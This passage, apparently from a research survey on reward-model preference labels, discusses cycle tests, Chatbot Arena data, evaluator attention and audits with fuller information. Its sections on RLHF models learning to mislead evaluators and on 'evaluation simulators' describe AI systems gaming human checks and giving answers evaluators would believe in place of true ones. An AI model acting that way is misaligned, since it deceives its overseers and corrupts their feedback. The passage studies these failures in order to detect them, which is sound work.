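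Real vote shares are noisy, so the sums are never exactly zero, and researchers need to know how much deviation chance alone would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026) develop formal tests for this in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They focus mainly on comparisons that give a margin, such as the points difference in a game, but also extend the tests to two-way choices. They prove that their tests for a fixed set of items can't detect lack of fit if the comparisons form no loops, or if the inconsistent triples are missing from the data.

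This is a serious limitation for reward models, because a dataset with two responses to each prompt has only one comparison per prompt and therefore no loops. The developer would need at least three responses to the same prompt, with votes on all three pairs, and enough votes to estimate each log-odds well. With 50 votes per pair, the standard error of the loop sum in the contract example would be about 0.6, so a true sum of 2.0 would usually be distinguishable from noise. With five votes per pair, the standard error would be about 1.9, and the same sum would be hard to distinguish from noise.

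### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The items are models, and each pair's vote share combines votes from many prompts. Of 57,477 votes on 64 models, 31% were ties, which Xing dropped. Xing then kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and the largest group of models connected by those pairs, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

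The analysis divides the variation in the log-odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic share was 4.2%. To see what chance would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes on each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these datasets and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them. The probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

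So a single score per model doesn't fully explain these votes, but it comes close. Using the best single scores instead of the observed vote shares adds a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 bits of this would remain without sampling noise. The corresponding loss in the contract example is about 0.06 bits. A misfit of the size seen in Arena could still swap the order of two models with nearly equal scores. No single loop of three models stood out, given how many Xing examined.

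The result depends on how the analysis treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the probability rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with fewer votes removed the effect. Xing suggests, perhaps rightly, that many uninformative votes dilute the signal. But people who can't see a difference presumably call a tie quite often, so ties are part of the evidence about attention. The result was more stable without ties. Lowering the minimum to 50 votes per pair gave a probability of 0.046, and raising it to 200 gave 0.008.

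*Inclusion Arena* (2025) provides a second sign of cycles. It compared Chatbot Arena with a platform that collects votes inside real apps. When the researchers fitted a model that allows cycles to both sets of votes, the Chatbot Arena votes looked closer to cyclic. This was a visual comparison of fitted values, and it doesn't show what causes the cycles.

Inattention isn't the only possible source of a cyclic part, since pooling different kinds of prompts can create one even if evaluators miss nothing. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where models A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and half are about writing, where all three are equally good. Within each kind of prompt, one score per model fits perfectly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time and A beats C 74% of the time, which gives a loop sum of about 0.55.

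Pooling people's rankings has the same effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses Condorcet's classic example. If a third of people rank three outputs A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Singh and Davidov also found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams, where no evaluator could have missed anything.

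There is some evidence that Arena votes mix groups of this kind. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 newer models in 116 languages. Rankings fitted to one language or language family matched that group's votes far better than the global ranking did, while rankings fitted to one type of task hardly improved on it. Part of the gain must be overfitting, since some groups had as few as 50 votes and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. Rankings fitted to random groups of votes gained less, which suggests that language matters, at least if the random groups were similarly small.

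Xing acknowledges that pooling across languages could explain the cycles, and says the result is consistent with the attention model but could also have other explanations. An obvious next step would be to repeat the test within a single language. If the cycles disappeared, pooling would be the likelier explanation, although a smaller sample would also make real cycles harder to detect.

### What a pass or a fail proves

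If labels fail the test, that rules out a single score for each output. It doesn't show that evaluators missed anything, because the labels in the pooling examples fail even though no evaluator missed anything. Passing the test is even weaker evidence that evaluators missed nothing, since several kinds of inattention produce labels that pass. In the first four rows below, the real values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

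| What lies behind the votes | A over B | B over C | A over C | Loop sum | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (multiplier 1) | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0 | A, B, C |
| Little attention everywhere (multiplier 0.1) | 52% | 52% | 55% | 0 | A, B, C |
| Uneven attention | 60% | 88% | 60% | 2.0 | B, A, C |
| Multiplier 0.5, and C's tidy layout adds 2 to its log-odds | 62% | 18% | 27% | 0 | C, A, B |
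| Full attention, three equal groups with different rankings | 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.1 | three-way tie |

When attention is uniformly low, the data still pass the check because all the log-odds shrink by the same factor. The outputs keep their order but look almost equally good, so a developer might conclude that the choice between them hardly matters. The data would pass even if the factor were zero and every vote were evenly split.

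The fourth row is the dangerous one because the worst output wins both of its comparisons, yet the votes fit a single score perfectly. Any bias that adds a fixed amount to an output's appeal, whatever its opponent, behaves this way. A preference for confident wording or familiar formats could easily do so. The fitted score is then the sum of the attended value and the bias, and the two can't be separated using the votes alone.

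The partially informed evaluators that Lang and colleagues study also always pass the loop-sum test. The average value they assign to each log acts as its score, so the loop sums are zero even where return ambiguity leaves the value of hidden errors completely undetermined.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives the same warning about its own checks on Bradley-Terry models, one of which looks for cycles. The checks test whether comparisons are consistent with one another and with a score, not whether the judges share a systematic bias.

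Xing advises developers to be especially suspicious of near-even votes on safety-relevant comparisons, since evaluators may have missed a large difference. This is sensible, but it would not catch the error in the backup scripts case, where a large majority voted the wrong way.

### Response times

If the labels don't contain the missing information, it has to come from another source. The easiest possible source to collect is how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites many psychology experiments in which people decided faster when their preferences were stronger.

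Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference in closeness is known for every choice, which is almost never the case with preference data. The multiplier on this difference, which measures how strongly it affected a person's choices, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At the smallest difference, the person with the lowest multiplier would be right about 61% of the time and the person with the highest about 94%.

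A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is small for one choice but hundreds of times what the label provides. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

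Xing concludes that response times are enough for a developer to tell a near-tie from a large difference that evaluators missed, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Both bars were in plain view, so slow choices generally meant small differences. The experiment didn't include any large differences that people couldn't see, and those might produce the same hesitation as a tie.

In the standard psychological model of such choices, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up towards one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. The evidence builds up faster when the person perceives a stronger difference, and the threshold is higher when they are more careful. A careful person who perceives a difference of 0.1 with a threshold of 1 and a hasty person who perceives a difference of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 both choose the better option 55%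 of the time, but the careful person takes about 25 times as long on average. Response times can therefore reveal haste, but they can't reveal that someone never considered a relevant fact. Someone who reads "Backup complete" and never thinks about the file will choose quickly, just like someone with a strong and well-founded preference.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this model for a different problem, estimating average utility when people want different things. As explained earlier, pooled choices alone don't determine that average. They prove that choices combined with response times do, even if every label comes from a different anonymous person, provided that everyone shares the same threshold. Their method performed as well as one that was given the threshold, both in simulations and on a dataset of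 choices between payments at different times. However, it recovers the average of the differences people perceived when they chose, which doesn't include faults that nobody noticed. The shared threshold is also a strong assumption. The sixfold range in the bars experiment could reflect different thresholds, although differences in eyesight or skill would look the same in the choices.

Evidence from actual chatbot comparisons is discouraging so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset that includes response times for its 227 annotators. Their method treats an annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences than their slower ones, and it groups comparisons by length to allow for reading time. It performed poorly, and they conclude that response time isn't a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. A likely reason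 is that annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Using agreement between annotators as the signal worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 points over the standard method. But agreement comes from the labels, so it can't reveal differences that every annotator missed.

### Where people look

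Eye-tracking gives a more detailed record. In the bars experiment, each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same increase as for one step in actual quality. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but notes that people may also look longer at what they are already about to choose.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the gaze of 30 people through 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. People who felt unsure switched between the images more often (0.38 times a second) than those who felt confident (0.31). The number of switches distinguished confident choices from less confident ones 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

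But a person who overlooks a sixth finger may still be very sure of their choice. The researchers removed pairs with severe visible faults from the existing datasets they used, and they didn't analyse whether people looked at particular parts of an image, so the study can't show what anyone missed.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses, one after the other, before choosing between them. Data like this include how long people spend on each word, so they could reveal that nobody read the paragraph containing an error, which would be direct evidence of a missed difference. If people did read the paragraph, they may still have missed the error, because someone can read a false sentence carefully and believe it. Eye-tracking also can't help with the backup scripts, because the saved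 file isn't on the screen.

### Asking about a possible oversight

As an alternative to watching evaluators, a developer can direct their attention to something and see whether their choices change. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tried this with people who teach a robot by guiding its arm. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, and the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on not spilling. The researchers model behaviour as depending on how much a person cares about a feature multiplied by how much they attend to it, so demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way as preference labels.

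The method looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations. The robot then names the feature, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. If the person still ignores the laptop, it becomes more likely that they don't care about the distance than that they overlooked it.

In a study with 12 people, the learned behaviour improved slightly when the robot named the feature (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1). It got slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation (by 0.018) or first showed what it had learned so far (by 0.016). However, most of this difference came from the analysis, because the researchers assumed that people were attending to a feature, and weighted the new demonstrations accordingly, only when the robot had named it. With the same weighting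 in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Participants' own reports were more direct evidence that the question worked as intended, since they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the feature the robot named. When they only watched the robot's behaviour, they often misidentified the problem.

The study also didn't test whether such questions can distinguish people who don't care about a feature from people who overlooked it. The researchers told everyone at the start to keep the cup away from the laptop, which ruled out indifference, and the robot always named the right feature.

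The same idea carries over to preference labels quite naturally. A developer could randomly ask half of the evaluators to consider whether each script really saves the data, without telling them the answer. In Xing's model, if the question changes attention but not the default, then

change in log-odds = change in attention multiplier × real difference

The default cancels out when the votes before and after the question are compared. If the question makes evaluators pay more attention, the direction of the change shows which output is better, even where the original majority was wrong. If an even vote moves to 80/20, the log-odds have changed by about 1.4, so the outputs weren't equally good despite the original split. If the vote stays even, the outputs may be close in value, or the evaluators may still be unable to see the difference.

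The assumption that the default stays the same is doubtful. Asking about a feature implies that it matters, and people may start favouring whichever output mentions it more. A developer could check for this by asking the same question about pairs known not to differ in that feature. A shift in the vote on those pairs would be a sign that the question itself had influenced people. Someone also has to think of the right question. Merker and colleagues could choose from a short list of features, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a chatbot's answer might be wrong.

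### What nobody has measured

The evidence for the attention model comes from separate sources, each incomplete. The bars experiment has known differences and response times, but no preferences. Chatbot Arena has preferences and loops, but its loops connect models rather than individual responses. The eye-tracking studies cover AI outputs but didn't record which faults people missed.

A more informative dataset could start with perhaps 100 prompts and three responses to each. Researchers would plant faults in some of the responses, ranging from obvious to well hidden. Collecting 50 votes on each of the three pairs per prompt would take about 15,000 judgments. Testing for cycles within a prompt would rule out pooling across prompts as their cause, and recording who voted would help check whether they came from pooling across people. Annotators would choose before answering any other question,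 so that the response time measured only the choice. Researchers could then see whether large hidden differences produce slower choices, or more switching back and forth, than real near-ties do. Nobody yet knows how often an even vote on chatbot responses hides a large difference.

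## Checking labels against judgments made with fuller information

To find out whether evaluators missed something, a developer can run a fuller-information audit. People judge a sample of the same comparisons again with more time, better tools or more evidence, and the developer counts how many labels change. Several research teams have compared people's judgments with known answers or better-informed judgments and found many mistakes, but they mostly measured accuracy, not how often the preferred output changes.

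### Three minutes with a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a system better at a task or only better at convincing people. One of their two models, both small by today's standards, answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators could consult the story but had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about 15 minutes just to read it. The correct answers came from people with no time limit.

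The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests for the problem, 34 on average.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
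| Stories, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The arrows run from before RLHF to after it. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval went largely to wrong outputs. Before RLHF, people with three minutes were wrong about the stories two times in five, compared with half the time for random guessing. After RLHF on judgments of similar answers, they did worse than random guessing. The 90% for programs represents nine out of ten students, and the statistical evidence for that result is borderline (p = 0.049).

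The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort. But the reward had depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the students' own tests were simple too. Wen and colleagues show a program from the trained model that passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3%.

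Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the story task weren't given the stories. The model in training was given only a short opening passage, which, according to GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and switched to a newer model that could process a whole story. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

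This weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches systems to mislead people, because developers would normally avoid training on questions that neither model has the information to answer. The evidence about human judgment is less affected, because the evaluators, unlike the models, had the stories and still approved many wrong answers. The flawed training is also an extreme case of partial observation. It could not reward correctness, so the main way to earn a higher score was to sound right.

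### When people get more to go on

Wen and colleagues asked for verdicts on single outputs. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) collected judgments closer to preference labels in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They used a language model to write pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. Three people compared every pair and called 18% of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they preferred the answer without the inserted errors 76.8% of the time, so about 19% of all their labels favoured the answer with the inserted errors. A few of those labels may have been right, because the model could have made errors of its own in the other answer.

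Findeis and colleagues also had AI judges compare the same pairs with and without a tool that checks facts on the web. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 63% of the time alone and 81% with the tool, so at least 18% of its verdicts changed. With a more elaborate prompt, the figures were 78% and 80%. Anywhere from 2% to 42% of verdicts could have changed in that case, because changes for the better and for the worse cancel out in an accuracy figure. Most of these studies likewise report accuracy before and after but not how many individual judgments changed.

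Adding more raters with the same information doesn't make up for a lack of fuller information. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people use web searches to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Measured against the verdicts of more careful raters, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six people who checked each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If everyone had been right 75% of the time on every sentence and made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The way Jain and colleagues counted ties and unsure answers may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from sentences on which most people make the same mistake, which is the case the jury theorem doesn't cover.

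The kind of help raters get also matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and showed its output to people rating the sentences it was least sure about. Search results and quotations made people's ratings more accurate at first, but stopped helping as the raters gained practice. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so at least 16% must have changed their answer, and over 40% were still wrong afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, whether true or false, accuracy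 went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Extra material can also help some evaluators more than others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, debate beat a single adviser by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics.

### When people learn how things turned out

Knowing the outcome can reveal differences between outputs that looked equally good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from a language model that played the customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen a simulated result of the purchase. Two hundred people then each used one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met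 their requirements, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have called the two chatbots equal. People who used the other chatbot also rated it twice, and their average hardly changed, so rating twice doesn't explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65.

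Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, went furthest in obtaining real outcomes. Expert reviewers first scored research ideas from people and from an AI system on how well they expected them to work. Forty-three researchers then each spent about 100 hours on average carrying out one idea, and new reviewers scored the results. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with so few ideas the final difference could easily be chance. The larger fall of the AI ideas is well supported (p = 0.003), and harsher reviewers in the second round can't easily explain it, because they would have lowered both groups' scores.

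### Running an audit

These studies show that limited views can cause serious errors, but the rates depend heavily on the task, so a developer can't borrow a figure from shopping advice and apply it to code. An audit measures the rate for the developer's own labels:

1. Decide what the fuller view will be before looking at any results. For a backup script it could mean running the script and opening the saved file. Evaluators should get evidence, not someone else's verdict.
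2. Draw comparisons at random from those intended for training the reward model.
3. Assign each one at random to a same-view group or a fuller-view group. In both groups, new evaluators judge the comparison without seeing the original label.
4. Compare how often the preferred output changes in the two groups.

Both groups of evaluators should come from the same population. If crowd workers judge with the original information and doctors judge with fuller information, some labels may change because doctors prefer a different style of answer.

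Suppose each group has 200 comparisons, and the preference changes in 20 of them with the same view and in 50 with the fuller view. The rates are 10% and 25%, a difference of 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.037

so a 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 22 points.

Without the same-view group, the developer would attribute all 50 changes to missing information, even though some labels change whenever anyone judges a comparison again, as the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. If the same-view group had also changed its preference in 50 cases, the audit would have given no evidence that the extra information mattered.

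The 15 points aren't quite the share of comparisons in which the fuller view reverses the favourite. If 10% of labels change by chance when the favourite stays the same, then about 90% change when it reverses, because chance also keeps a few labels where they were. Each reversed comparison therefore adds only 80 points to the chance of a change, and the share of reversals is about

0.15 / (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 19%

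This assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison and under both views. The correction is much larger with noisier evaluators. If 32% of labels changed by chance, an excess of 15 points would mean that about 42% of favourites had reversed.

In the backup example, a group with the same view as the original evaluators would change only about 8% of the labels. If evaluators with the fuller view open the saved file and all choose the script that works, 96% of the labels change. The audit detects a fault that the Bayes error, repeated questions and tests for cycles all miss.

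The developer should also check which way the labels change. If the changes have nothing in common, the original mistakes will mostly make the reward model less precise. If most of them go against the output with tidier messages, training on the original labels would have made the reward model favour tidy messages.

### Comparisons that nobody can check

Some comparisons can't be judged with fuller information yet. For example, nobody can know today whether advice about retirement savings will work out. Other comparisons would take impractically long to check. If each output took 100 hours to test, as the research ideas did, testing both outputs in each of the 200 comparisons in the fuller-view group would take 40,000 hours.

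Suppose a developer can check 80% of comparisons, and 15% of the labels on those point the wrong way. These wrong labels make up 12% of the whole dataset. The labels on the other 20% might all be right or all be wrong, so the overall share of wrong labels lies between

0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0 = 12%  and  0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 1 = 32%

The range is always as wide as the share of comparisons that nobody can check, so a bigger audit doesn't narrow it. If the developer could check 95% of comparisons, the range would be about 14% to 19%, and if they could check only half, it would be about 8% to 58%. Sampling error widens the range further. If the 15% could be anything from 8% to 22%, the range when 80% of comparisons can be checked grows to between 6% and 38%.

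People probably judge the unchecked comparisons worse than the checked ones, because facts that an auditor can't find are usually hard for an ordinary evaluator to find too. The error rate for the whole dataset is therefore probably higher than the 15% found among the checked comparisons. If the developer assumes that the error rate among the unchecked comparisons is at least 15%, the lower limit for the whole dataset rises from 12% to 15%. The upper limit stays at 32%, which is the rate if every unchecked label is wrong. That is very unlikely, but the audit provides no way to estimate how unlikely.

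### Why a good result may not last

An audit covers only the outputs sampled for it, and later selection or training can change which outputs the system produces. Suppose 1% of a system's responses have a hidden fault that makes them look better than any sound response. An audit of random responses would show that the fault is rare. But if the developer uses best-of-N sampling with 16 responses, about 15% of the time at least one has the fault and gets the highest reward score. With 100 responses, the figure is about 63%. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect by making faulty responses more common.

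In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators were wrong about 31% of the time before RLHF and 46% of the time after it. Flaws in the training may have inflated this increase, but some increase is expected when a system learns to satisfy an incomplete check. A developer therefore has to audit evaluators again on outputs from the trained system, ideally those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to contain hidden faults.

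Rare faults are also easy to miss. If 1% of comparisons contain one, a fuller-view group of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. Even the expected two cases would be too few to detect with an interval that extends about seven points either way. Someone who reads the changed labels one by one might still notice them.

People with fuller information may still misjudge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, more than 40% of people still chose the false statement after a whole debate. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts judge the quality of citations by shortcuts, and suggests tools that show them the relevant passages of the cited work. If ordinary evaluators and experts both count the citations, an audit by experts will change few labels, even though nobody has checked whether the cited works support the text. A small difference between the two groups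 is therefore evidence only against faults that the fuller information could have revealed.

### When only the AI has the facts

An AI system may have information about its output that no evaluator can get. The belief modelling described earlier and an audit of the comparisons that people can't check would both need this information. A developer could try to obtain it by training the system to answer questions about its output, rewarding correct answers where people can verify them.

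In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training a system on correct labels does not guarantee honest answers elsewhere. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it believes most likely to be true. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. In their example, a system learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. As long as the engineer is always right, both kinds of system give the same answers and earn the same reward. When code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to see, the honest system reports it, but the evaluation simulator calls the code correct.

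The result holds under these assumptions:

- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess, and training uses nothing about the system except its behaviour.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method has no preference between systems that do equally well, and as well as possible, in the training situations.
- The developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.

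Friedl and colleagues conclude only that training may produce an evaluation simulator. Real training methods favour some solutions over others and might favour honest systems, but a developer would need evidence that they do. Auditing the system's answers can't provide that evidence, because an evaluation simulator passes every check the evaluator can make. The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

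They also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In almost all environments that meet some further conditions, every system that performs as well as possible under all changes to its environment is then an evaluation simulator. The main conditions are that the best answers depend on the situation and that the system's answers affect only its reward. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. An audit that finds labels changing in a consistent direction is therefore more worrying than one that finds the same number of scattered changes.

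### When checking is cheap

For some tasks, the fuller view is easy enough to provide that every evaluator can have it from the start. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people ask for a program and try out two running versions before voting. For a web page or a game, this immediately shows them what would be hard to work out from the code. The site has no comparison group who voted without running anything, so it doesn't give a reversal rate.

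Zhuo and colleagues tested AI judges on about 4,700 of these comparisons, with and without the results of running the code. Thirteen of the 15 judges matched the human votes more often when they had the results. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%. Choosing at random among A, B and a tie would match a third of the votes. The other two judges did much worse with the results, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, so some judges apparently couldn't use the extra information.

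People can run a program and still miss its errors, however. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run every program, but they still approved 48% of the wrong ones from the trained model. They ran them on inputs that were too simple. The full set of tests caught these errors with almost no extra work, because someone had already written it.

Limited views are therefore least worrying where a developer has a reliable check of correctness, such as a thorough set of tests or an answer key. The developer can then check every output instead of a sample, and reward correctness directly. They would still need people's preferences for qualities that the tests don't cover, such as whether the code is easy to read. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness, the models did get better at the tasks, and evaluators accepted their remaining wrong answers far less often.
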